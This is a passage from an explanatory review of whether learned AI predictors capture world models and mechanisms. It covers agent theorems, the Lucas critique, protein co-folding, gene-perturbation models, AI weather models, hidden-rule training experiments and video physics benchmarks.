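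A bounded failure rate on every goal is a strong requirement, because real agents usually fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the theorem. This result is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

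A companion theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the next state. We can't infer useful limits on any transition probability from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, it would choose the same action whether the chances of success for two actions were 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1.

A next-token predictor may still have a world model even though it looks only one step ahead. It outputs probabilities, which reveal more than a single choice does. Being right at every step can also require information about the distant future, as the cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit showed.

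### Agents that can't see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't fully observe the state, as is usual outside simple simulations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to this case. It also allows agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent could reach a failure rate of one half by tossing a coin on every bet, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

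The extension is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true states, which the agent can't see. In the proof, only the initial bet requires knowledge of the environment. After its first action, the agent moves at random, and with unlimited time it will eventually make the required attempts without detecting that it has.

Suppose fog hides the pond so completely that all five pads look the same to the frog. The theorem still applies, and we can still work out from an optimal agent's bets how slippery each pad is. But the agent cannot tell where the frog is. In the terms used here, its choices contain the dynamics without the map $\phi$ from observations to states. The result would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, because every policy would then do equally well in the fog, and an optimal agent could know nothing about the pond. Cifuentes also points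 out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

He also found a simpler set of bets for agents that don't choose at random. Each bet is between a sequence of all successes and a sequence of all failures. For the slippery pad, a perfect agent prefers three successes in a row (probability 0.34) to a single failure (0.30), so the probability of success must be above 0.68. It prefers a single failure to four successes in a row (0.24), so the probability must be below 0.72. These two choices narrow the range further than the ten-jump bets did. With this simpler set, the error shrinks roughly as $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

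### What "contains" means

The theorem shows that an observer who asks enough questions can extract a world model from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

A table could satisfy the theorem. Suppose someone works out the right answer to every bet about the frog and stores the answers in a table. The table doesn't contain the number 0.7, but anyone can estimate that number from the point where the answers switch. The theorem doesn't cover what happens inside the agent, so it doesn't show that the agent meets the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

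The original theorem also assumes much of what the taxi and Othello experiments were testing. Its agent observes the state directly, so unlike the taxi models, it doesn't have to work out that two different histories lead to the same place. The taxi models trained on shortest routes also failed the theorem's main condition in practice, because they couldn't handle detours.

Within its setting, though, the theorem is a serious answer to Rodney Brooks's argument that the world is its own best model. An agent that only reacts to what it sees could bring the frog back to pad 2 as often as necessary, but it can't see in advance which bet is better. To choose well every time, it needs something equivalent to knowing the odds.

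Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. As Richens and colleagues explain, it proves that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as the model because it assigns an action to each state. People often cite the theorem as proof of a much broader claim, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system.

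However, the policy may assign the same action to every state, a weakness that John Wentworth also discussed in 2021. For example, a regulator might have to keep the water level constant in a tank with a large drain. If it leaves the drain open, the tank stays empty however much water flows in. This policy is optimal, but it contains no information about the inflow. An agent with a single fixed response could not meet the condition that Richens and colleagues impose, because it would always make the same first move and would lose whenever it could win only the other bet.

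## Do prediction models used in science capture mechanisms?

Biologists and weather forecasters already use learned predictors, sometimes for questions that go beyond the training conditions, such as what happens if a protein changes or someone switches a gene off. The results so far are mixed. Models that predict protein structures often leave a small molecule in place even after researchers have destroyed its binding site. Models of gene activity have struggled to beat simple averages. Weather models respond to artificial disturbances much as the real atmosphere would, but one trained without severe tropical cyclones could not forecast them.

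### Forecasting and intervening

Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model can forecast the economy well and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new policy.

One of his examples is household spending. Suppose people spend a fixed share $k$ of their permanent income, meaning the steady income that would be worth as much as everything they expect to earn. They forecast their income from its past values, so an economist who sees only incomes $y$ and spending $c$ will find, apart from random variation,

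$$c_t = k(1-\beta)\,y_t + k\beta(1-\lambda)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\lambda^j y_{t-j},$$

where $\beta$ is the value people put on next year's money relative to this year's, and $\lambda$ sets how slowly the influence of older incomes fades. With $k = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, households spend \$387 of an unexplained extra \$1,000 in the first year. The equation works as long as raises and windfalls keep arriving in the usual mix.

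Now the government announces a payment of \$1,000. Households immediately spend \$900 more if the payment will come every year, but only \$45 more if it will come once. The equation predicts that they will spend \$387 more in both cases, because the income history is the same. Households base their spending on expected income, and the equation used past income as a proxy for it.

The errors can be large. Lucas estimated that an investment tax credit could have about 4.5 times the effect that standard methods predicted if firms knew it would typically last one year and then disappear for five. Firms would hurry to use it while it lasted. He didn't dispute that the big economic models of his day were good at short-term forecasting, but he argued that this was no evidence that they could compare policies.

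In economics, people's rules of behavior change when policy changes, because people revise their expectations. Atoms and air have no expectations, so a model with the right physics would remain valid after an intervention. But in either field, a predictor can rely on a proxy for the state while conditions stay familiar, and an intervention may break the link between the proxy and the state.

### Proteins with a ruined binding site

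AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a molecule that binds to it. They take in the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure, and output a position for every atom. The mechanism that determines the real positions is physical forces. Opposite charges attract, atoms can't overlap, and the ligand stays in a pocket of the protein only if that is energetically more favorable than moving into the surrounding water.

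AlphaFold 3 is very accurate on ordinary cases. On a standard benchmark, it placed about 81 percent of ligands within 2 angstroms (0.2 nanometers) of their measured positions. When it was also given the binding site, it placed over 93 percent that accurately, compared with about 60 percent for AutoDock Vina, a traditional physics-based program.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) changed proteins so that the ligand should no longer fit. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP, first with glycine, which has almost no side chain, then with bulky phenylalanine, and finally with amino acids as different as possible from the originals. They checked their expectations with physics simulations of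 ATP moving in and out of each pocket.

| Replacement | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Predictions of four co-folding models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | All put ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine | 0.42 | All keep the same binding position |
| Phenylalanine | 0.00 | Two keep ATP fully in the pocket, two shift it |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | All keep ATP in the original site |

The glycine result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation also found ATP in the pocket 42 percent of the time. The last two rows are much stronger evidence. Several of those predictions even had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 was in the models' training data, but memorization can't fully explain the results, because three of the four models kept the ligand in nearly the same place through all three changes with MEK1, an enzyme outside the training data.

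Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78 percent placed the ligand correctly before any changes to the binding pocket, and 42 to 52 percent still did after them. The model therefore reacts to a ruined pocket in a good share of cases, but more often than not it keeps a correct placement even when the features that made it correct are gone.

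The models' predictions also changed with some changes to the ligand. Adding methyl groups to glucose removes the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. In simulations, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 with one methyl group and to 0.06 with two. AlphaFold 3 moved the sugar out gradually as the groups accumulated. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first. The study counts this as the expected response, but it was too early, since the sugar was still likely to bind at that point in the study's own simulations.

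The models' inputs probably explain much of this failure. Besides the sequence, most co-folding models receive related sequences and known structures of similar proteins from a database search. Changing 11 amino acids hardly affects which relatives the search finds, so much of the input still describes a protein with an intact pocket. Running the models without these extra inputs would show how much of the failure comes from them. Training is another likely cause, because the experimental structures that the models learn from mostly show ligands that bind, so the models get little training in leaving a pocket empty.

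More recent evidence on these models is mixed. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) found that accuracy correlates strongly with how similar a test case is to the training data. But *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) found that co-folding was better than the docking program DOCK3.7 at predicting how more than 500 new ligands sit in a coronavirus protein.

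Co-folding can therefore be very useful to a chemist looking for new ligands for a known, intact pocket, even if it doesn't get the physics right. But predicting whether a mutation will make a virus resistant to a drug involves a changed pocket, and resistance can come from a single changed amino acid. Masters and colleagues didn't test such cases directly, but a model that doesn't respond to 11 replacements probably won't respond to one.

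### Cells after a gene is switched on or off

Single-cell foundation models train on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. Researchers hope to use them to predict the effects of perturbations, such as how the activity of all the other genes changes when an experiment turns one gene up or down. The underlying state would include which regulatory molecules are active in the cell, and the dynamics would be the rules for which genes those molecules turn up or down.

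Observing undisturbed cells may not be enough to tell which genes control which. If genes A and B tend to be active together, A may switch on B, B may switch on A, or a third gene may control both. All three arrangements can produce the same correlation, but switching off A affects B only in the first.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with very crude alternatives. They used an experiment on cancer cells that had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simplest serious competitor just added up the single effects,

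$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_\varnothing,$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are gene activities after each single perturbation and $y_\varnothing$ is the activity in untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If A alone doubles a gene's activity and B alone triples it, the formula predicts a sixfold rise. It uses no data on pairs at all, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error.

Adding the effects of single perturbations ignores how genes regulate one another, so a model that captured this regulation should do best where the sum is wrong, for example when two genes act through the same pathway and perturbing the second adds little. The researchers found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that predicts no change from untreated cells. That baseline can find some interactions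 because "no change" is far from the sum when the single effects are large, and in some of those cases the true effect falls short of the sum. The deep-learning models rarely predicted that two perturbations would strengthen each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

For genes that were not perturbed in the training experiments, none of the models consistently beat the average of the training perturbations. The best method was a linear model that took its description of each perturbation from experiments on a different cell line. Pretraining on ordinary cells gave only a small advantage over random numbers. The data that helped most came from interventions, much as Lucas would have expected.

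These tests used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, which some foundation models exclude from their training data. But other groups have reported similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple baseline that outperforms the leading deep-learning models, and *Systema* (2025) found that averages did about as well as established methods across ten datasets.

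The 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question still open, pointing to newer benchmarks in which foundation models come out ahead on some measures. A better score would show that these models are useful for something, but they would need to predict the interactions before we could conclude that they have captured regulation.

### Weather models and artificial disturbances

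A weather model has less to infer, because it receives much of the state directly. It takes a grid of temperatures, winds, pressures and humidities around the globe and predicts the same grid some hours later. The open question is whether it has learned the dynamics or only which weather patterns usually follow which.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, examined this by giving the model Pangu-Weather situations unlike any in its training data. They started from the average weather of a season, $\bar x$, which is smoother than any real day. They then subtracted the change that the model $N$ would make to this average in one step:

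$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - \big[N(\bar x) - \bar x\big].$$

If the simulated atmosphere starts at $\bar x$, it stays there, so anything that happens after the researchers add a local disturbance is a response to it. The effects spread outward from the disturbance, as they do in the real atmosphere. The researchers had expected the model to react all over the globe at once, since nothing in its training prevents that.

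The hardest test started with an area of low pressure about 5 km up, without any of the winds that normally go with it. Real air would rush toward the low, and the Earth's rotation would then turn it until it circled the low. After one hour, the model's air was moving inward at about 5 meters per second. After three hours it was moving twice as fast and had started to turn clockwise, and after six hours it was moving nearly parallel to the pressure contours. The timing is about right for that latitude.

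They also added weak low-pressure systems to the tropical Atlantic. Systems with pressure less than about 5 hectopascals below their surroundings did not develop, while stronger ones grew rapidly into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the moisture from the air, a system that had previously become a hurricane died away, which is correct because condensing water vapor powers these storms.

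This is good evidence of learned dynamics, and better than a forecasting score could provide. However, Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies, and they describe the agreement as qualitative. They didn't run the same disturbances through a physics-based model.

### Storms stronger than any in training

The hurricanes in that test began from unfamiliar conditions, but Pangu-Weather's training data included plenty of strong hurricanes. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests a model trained without them. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. To create artificial ones, the researchers retrained the model FourCastNet without any weather maps in which tropical pressure fell below 988 hPa, which removed roughly the storms of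 Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. They then tested it on 20 storms whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The retrained model forecast these storms' tracks about as well as a model trained on the full data, but it was worse at forecasting their strength. Its storms stopped deepening soon after they reached the maximum strength in the training data, and their pressure barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any in training, the model weakened it. A control model trained with the same amount of data removed at random did not have this problem, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The problem did not show up in average scores for global weather.

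The model's training data still contained equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help it forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature contrasts instead of condensing moisture. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, the model could still forecast many of the strong storms there. It had evidently learned something about tropical cyclones that it could apply to another ocean, but it couldn't extend this to storms stronger than any it had trained on.

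The study also checked whether FourCastNet's storms obeyed a basic physical law. In a real cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the inward pull of the low pressure balances the outward forces on the circling wind. FourCastNet's storms broke this balance within about 200 km of the center, even when the model had trained on all the data. The model still forecast the storms' strength fairly well, so those forecasts did not require this piece of physics.

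In April 2024, a rainstorm flooded Dubai, dropping 60 mm around the city in 12 hours. Two newer models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that the models had learned from similar, wetter storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. To test this, they capped the rainfall of the similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm and fine-tuned GraphCast on the altered data. Its Dubai forecast dropped to just over 30 mm, although it still got the winds and pressures right.

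This shows that GraphCast's Dubai forecast depends on storms in other places. It's weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the capped data contain powerful storms with falsely low rainfall, which train it to predict no more than 30 mm from such storms. Removing the storms from the training data, as in the cyclone study, would be a cleaner test, but the researchers considered retraining GraphCast too expensive.

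### Records and average forecasts

In October 2026, several studies reported much better results for extreme weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models beat the leading physics-based ensemble at forecasting record-breaking heat in every region it examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) found the same for most of the variables and lead times it covered.

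These studies used probabilistic models, which produce many possible forecasts. Earlier AI models mostly produced a single forecast, and training pushed it toward the average outcome. If there is a 10 percent chance of 45°C and a 90 percent chance of 35°C, the single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 36°C, even for a forecaster who understands the atmosphere perfectly. A model may therefore miss a record because it was trained to output the average, even if its dynamics are correct. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the ranking of AI and physics-based models depends strongly on how a score treats false alarms and misses.

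This doesn't explain the failure in the cyclone experiment, because the FourCastNet versions trained with and without strong storms had the same training objective and only one failed. The new results on local records don't contradict the experiment either, because a record in one place may be ordinary elsewhere.

The newest AI models now forecast tropical cyclones better than physics-based models in important respects. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's FGN gave better location forecasts than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. FGN still underestimated the strongest winds. But once the researchers had corrected for errors in wind speed and central pressure separately, it largely reproduced how the two vary together, even though its training scored each variable at each location separately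 and never rewarded getting that relationship right.

The weak winds come at least partly from the training data, whose coarse global grids smooth out a cyclone's core. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, added records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data. Their model forecast wind strength better than a specialized high-resolution physics model, and its five-day position forecasts were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading global ensemble.

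For someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast next week, these accuracy figures matter far more than whether the model has the right physics, provided the storm resembles others on record. But climate researchers often ask about storms unlike any on record. They would like to run fast AI models for thousands of simulated years to estimate how often a coast will see a storm stronger than any so far. If such a model weakens every storm that becomes stronger than those in its training data, as the retrained FourCastNet did, a longer run will repeat the error. Sun and colleagues suggest in the cyclone study that physics-based models could generate these stronger storms for AI models to train on.

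## Can more data close the gap?

More data makes a model better at cases like the ones it has seen. It may not lead the model to the rule behind those cases, which would let it work out new ones. In a 2026 experiment, small networks that predicted one step at a time never worked out the cases missing from their training data, however long they trained. Networks that had to predict across two steps worked out most of them from the same data. Video models improve as their training data cover more situations, but still fail in situations the data don't cover. The largest AI systems can do far more than any of these networks, but it is hard to tell how much of their progress comes from data.

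### Quantity, coverage and size

"More data" can mean more samples of the same kind, such as extra shortest routes through Manhattan, or samples that cover more of the possible states, as the random walks did. Companies usually make their models larger at the same time, so "scaling" tends to mean all three changes.

More samples of the same kind make predictions more precise in familiar situations, but a million more shortest routes would still contain no wrong turns. Data with wider coverage supplies the missing cases, but a good score is then weak evidence of inference because the model may have memorized them. The agent on the line has only 13 legal moves, counting "stay", so a model trained on all 13 could store them in a table and predict every one correctly without representing that "left" undoes "right".

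A fair test therefore leaves out only cases that can be worked out from the remaining data. Suppose the training data omit what "left" does at position 4, but show that "right" leads from 3 to 4 and that "left" undoes "right" everywhere else. A model that has learned the pattern can predict that "left" leads from 4 to 3. If the data didn't imply the answer, a failure wouldn't show that the model had missed the pattern. The test of the orbit model had this problem because it asked for forces that depend on a planet's unknown mass.

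### Worlds with a hidden rule

Detkov and Thomson (2026) built worlds for this kind of test in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* Each world has numbered states and a few actions, and each action leads from every state to some state. A hidden rule makes two different sequences of actions always end in the same state.

| Rule | What it means | Example of an implied transition |
|---|---|---|
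| Inverse | "Right" undoes "left" | If "left" leads from 2 to 1, "right" leads from 1 to 2 |
| Commutativity | The order of two actions doesn't matter | "Forward, right" ends where "right, forward" does |
| Composition | One action equals two others in a row | A parent's parent is a grandparent |
| Periodicity | Repeating an action *k* times returns to the start | With *k* = 3, steps from 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 imply a step from 3 to 1 |
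| Copy | Two actions do the same thing | If A leads from 1 to 2, so does B |

Apart from the rule, the worlds were random. "Left" might lead from state 7 to state 519, so a state's number didn't help predict where a move led. Most of the worlds had 1,024 states. The researchers held out 5 percent of the transitions and checked that each one could be deduced from the rule and the other 95 percent. The networks had to learn the rule itself from the transitions.

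The networks trained on paths of two actions, such as "start at 7, left, 519, left, 33". In both versions of the training, the network learns to predict the middle state from the start and the first action. In next-state training, it also learns to predict the end of the path from the start, the middle state and both actions. In compositional training, it learns to predict the end without the middle state, from only the start and the two actions. Both versions use the same paths, none of which contains a held-out transition.

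Models trained to predict the next state learned every transition in their training data but none of the unseen ones. The researchers tried larger transformers, larger worlds and longer training on the inverse rule.

| What varied | Range | Seen transitions | Unseen transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.33 to 5.57 million | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| States in the world | 1,024 to 8,192 | 100% | 0.1–0.4% |
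| Training steps | 15,000 to 300,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Compositional training, 8,192 states | – | 100% | 97.0% |

In a world of 1,024 states, getting 0.4 percent of the held-out transitions right means less than one correct answer. Recurrent and state-space networks failed in the same way, and every architecture failed on all rules except copy. With compositional training, average accuracy was 96 percent for the inverse, commutativity and composition rules, and 100 percent for copy.

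In 64 percent of their errors on unseen transitions, next-state networks predicted the state that a different action leads to from the same starting state. They behaved as if the copy rule held, although the data contradicted it at almost every state. This is probably because the inputs "7, left" and "7, right" share a state, so a network that has seen only one of them tends to give a similar output for the other.

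The scaling runs stop at about 10 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the orbit model. Increasing size was not an easy fix within that range, but the runs can't show what happens in networks thousands of times larger. The random numbering also makes the task unusually hard. In natural data, neighboring states often resemble each other, which gives a network another clue.

### Why hiding a state helps

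When the middle state is visible, the network needs only the latest state and action to predict the next state. A table with one entry for each of the 1,946 seen transitions would predict every path perfectly, without any entry depending on another. Once the network has learned the equivalent of this table, its training loss is close to zero, so learning a rule would barely reduce the loss further, even with more training steps or parameters.

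When the middle state is hidden, a network would need about 3,700 more entries to memorize the two-step answers. It can avoid this by chaining two one-step predictions. In the inverse world, about half of the two-step paths are "left, right" or "right, left", which return to the start. Suppose the network was never trained on "right" from state 1 but has learned that "left" leads from 2 to 1. If it has also learned that "left, right" returns to the start, it will answer 2 for that path from state 2. To compute this one step at a time, it has to treat "right" as leading from 1 to 2, which is the missing transition.

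This reconstruction is plausible and fits Detkov and Thomson's general explanation that visible intermediate states encourage a network to solve each step locally. But it can't fully explain the results. It implies that a network should learn that three repetitions of an action lead back to the start once its paths are long enough to contain the full loop. The researchers tried loops of three, four and five actions with paths of up to eight, and compositional training stayed at chance throughout.

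Compositional training was also slow to work. On the inverse rule, transformers had learned all the seen transitions after 1,200 steps but needed about 16,000 to recover half of the unseen ones. Freeborn's addition network showed a similar delay.

The most direct test of whether more data can close the gap is an experiment on the composition rule, in which researchers varied how many of the 1,024 transitions for the combined action the network saw.

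| Transitions seen | 31 | 62 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 922 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen transitions recovered, compositional training | 2% | 4% | 11% | 24% | 62% | 93% |

Next-state training recovered none of them with any amount of data. More data helped a great deal here, but only with an objective that rewarded the network for using it.

The distinction may also help explain why the random-walk and synthetic-game networks learned so much about state. The taxi and Othello networks received only moves and had to infer the position, which is closer to compositional training. The orbit model received the planets' positions at every step, as in next-state training. However, these experiments also differ in many other ways.

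### Consequences of consequences

Some missing transitions follow directly from seen ones, while others follow only after the network has inferred other missing transitions. Detkov and Thomson call the number of rounds of inference a transition requires its proof depth. Suppose "forward" and "right" commute, and in the data "forward" leads from 1 to 0, "right" from 0 to 2, and "right" from 1 to 3. Then "forward" must lead from 3 to 2, because taking the two actions from 1 in either order must end in the same place. This transition has depth 1. A transition that can be derived only by using this one has depth 2.

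Transformers trained on two-action paths recovered 95 percent of the transitions at depth 1, 49 percent at depth 2, 15 percent at depth 3 and 5 percent at depth 4, and were at chance beyond that. Errors at depth 1 can't explain the drop to 49 percent. Even if a depth-2 transition needed three inferred premises, each independently right 95 percent of the time, all three would be right 86 percent of the time.

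Longer paths helped. With four actions per path, the networks recovered 95 percent of transitions at depth 2 but leveled off at roughly 20 percent for the deepest ones. They learned shallower transitions first, reaching half their final accuracy after 26,000 training steps at depth 1, 50,000 at depth 2 and 102,000 at depth 3. Only 3 percent of their correct inferences came before they had learned the necessary premises, compared with 11 percent when the researchers shuffled transitions of the same depth. The networks therefore seem to build on their own earlier inferences, but slowly and with many errors.

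### A simulated room and a family tree

The same contrast appeared in more realistic settings. In one, an agent moves left, right, forward or back through AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D environment, and a transformer predicts its next view. Usually, "left" undoes "right" and the order of two moves doesn't matter, except where the agent bumps into an obstacle. The held-out transitions were away from obstacles.

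| Method | Inverse | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the pixels of the current view | 41% | 44% |
| Predicting the next view | 50% | 51% |
| Predicting views with the middle one hidden | 83% | 93% |
| Predicting states with the middle one hidden | 94% | 98% |

Ordinary next-view training did only slightly better than sliding the picture sideways. It did no better than chance when the transformer predicted numbered states, which don't look alike, so its 50 percent on images probably came mostly from visual similarity.

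For language, the researchers fine-tuned models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on family, predecessor and successor relations among 512 renamed people from Wikidata. One version of the text named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", while the other left her out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The models then had to complete sentences about relations they had not seen. They were correct about 1 percent of the time with the middle person included, but without her they scored 45 percent on the inverse rule and 73 percent on composition.

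A shortcut in the training data makes the 73 percent less impressive. The statement "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" is nearly the same as "Vera is Dana's grandparent." In the abstract worlds, removing such paths from the training data lowered the composition score from 92 to 50 percent. This is still far above chance, so the shortcut explains only part of the result.

Neither version taught the models that if Dana's parent is Ines, then Ines's child is Dana. They seem to fail because parents can have several children. In an artificial family tree, compositional training recovered 99 percent of missing relations when everyone had one child. The recovery rate fell to 63 percent when each parent had a 10 percent chance of a second child, and to 3 percent or less when that chance was 75 percent. Parents in the Wikidata set had 2.5 children on average.

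These models had to answer from what fine-tuning had stored in their weights, without the original facts in the prompt to reason from.

### Moving balls

Video models were an early test case for the idea that scale would produce world models. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained such models from scratch on simulated scenes of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball thrown sideways. Each model received three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest of the video. The researchers then measured the error in the balls' velocities.

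Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, larger models trained on more videos were more accurate. For the ball at constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 with 22.5 million parameters and 30,000 videos to 0.012 with 310 million parameters and 3 million videos. The correct videos, measured the same way, have an error of 0.010, so little further improvement was possible.

Outside that range, the large model trained on 3 million videos had an error of 0.427. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million, with no clear trend. The failure is striking because the ball simply keeps moving at the same speed.

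In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of videos at 200,000 and changed only which speeds they covered. When the training data skipped speeds between 1.25 and 3.75, balls that started at those speeds sped up or slowed down in the model's output until they resembled the training videos. Narrowing the gap mostly removed the problem, as did restoring part of the missing range without adding videos.

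The models appeared to imitate the closest training example. One had trained on red balls and blue squares. When shown a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square in the next frames, and when shown a red square, it produced a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. The retrained FourCastNet made a similar error when it weakened storms that were stronger than any in its training data.

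Kang and colleagues also tested new combinations of familiar objects. Each video showed a red ball and four of eight kinds of object falling and colliding, which allows 70 combinations. They kept ten of these for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Training combinations | Training videos | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations |
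|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Model size also helped, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced 24 percent abnormal videos. The number of combinations and the number of videos increased together in this test, but the number of combinations seems to matter more, because the model trained on only six already had enough videos to do well on those six.

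The improvement is real, but the new combinations end up quite close to ones in the training set. Each new combination shares three of its four objects with 16 others, and at least seven of those 16 must be among the 60 used for training. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 456 million parameters, and their training included no real video.

### Asking for the Moon's gravity

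Early physics tests of public video models mostly checked whether a video looked right. *WorldModelBench* (2025) checks whether objects float, pass through one another or move without a cause. *Towards World Simulator* (2024) found that larger models made some of these errors less often but still did poorly on phenomena that involve motion. A video can also look right when its physics is wrong for the setting, as when a ball falls on the Moon as it would on Earth, which seems natural to most viewers.

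*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the physics in videos generated by ten models. Each model received a starting image of household objects and a prompt that stated the gravity, friction and initial speed. The researchers then simulated each scene with many different values to find which best matched the generated motion. On physically correct videos, this method recovered gravity to within 3.6 percent.

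The lowest error of any model was 74 percent for gravity, 69 percent for friction and 54 percent for speed. These figures can include penalties for videos in which the researchers couldn't measure the motion, so the correlations are clearer evidence. Across the ten models, the correlation between the gravity in the prompt and the gravity in the video was between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error, but in one video meant to have the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², objects moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², stronger than the Earth's.

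The study also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a fast book knocks a can onto a shelf and a slower book doesn't. The best model got both outcomes right for 42 percent of the pairs when the prompts could describe the outcome. With prompts that left it out, the ten models scored between 0 and 12 percent. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) also raises the concern that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the text described the fall.

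A model can learn very little about this from ordinary video, since almost everything in it happens under the Earth's gravity and captions rarely mention friction. Li and colleagues simulated 72,000 videos of 20 types of interaction, varying these conditions, and fine-tuned a model on 16 of the types. On the other four, its error fell from 140 percent to between 40 and 69 percent for gravity, and from 93 percent to between 13 and 16 percent for speed. Those four types used familiar objects and the same ranges of values, so the result shows transfer to new interactions but not to new physical conditions. Outcomes improved less. The share of correct pairs rose from 0 to 15 percent in one version with standard prompts, but fell from 8 to 5 percent in another with detailed prompts.

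The ten models did not include Google's or OpenAI's video systems, which might do better. Testing unusual conditions is also difficult because the videos often can't be measured. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prompted the model LTX-Video 110 times for pendulums outside the usual range and got one clip that passed their checks. The survey *World Models* leaves open whether passively recorded video can ever be enough, or whether a model has to act and observe the results.

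### Do larger models converge?

Another argument is that scale alone leads to a good description of the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) surveys evidence that different networks represent data in increasingly similar ways. As vision models and language models grew, they became more similar in which items they represented as alike. The hypothesis is that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues offers one reason they might, because a network with enough tasks benefits from calculating the hidden variables that the tasks share.

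Whether two models count as similar depends on how similarity is measured. A common measure uses pictures with captions. It finds each picture's nearest neighbors according to a vision model and each caption's nearest neighbors according to a language model, then counts how many neighbors match. Two models can match on this measure and still differ in the distances between items. Suppose one model places cat, dog, car and truck along a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Every item has the same nearest neighbor in both models. The shortest set of links that joins all four items also runs from cat to dog to car to truck in both. But the first model places cat ten times as far from car as from dog, and the second only three times as far.

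Later work found more agreement of the first two kinds than of the last. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) examined how the comparisons were made. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models can then score higher by luck, because they have more layers to compare. A 24-layer network forms 288 pairs of layers with a 12-layer network and 1,152 with a 48-layer network. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, the growth in agreement about which items are neighbors remained, but the growth in agreement on overall geometry largely disappeared.

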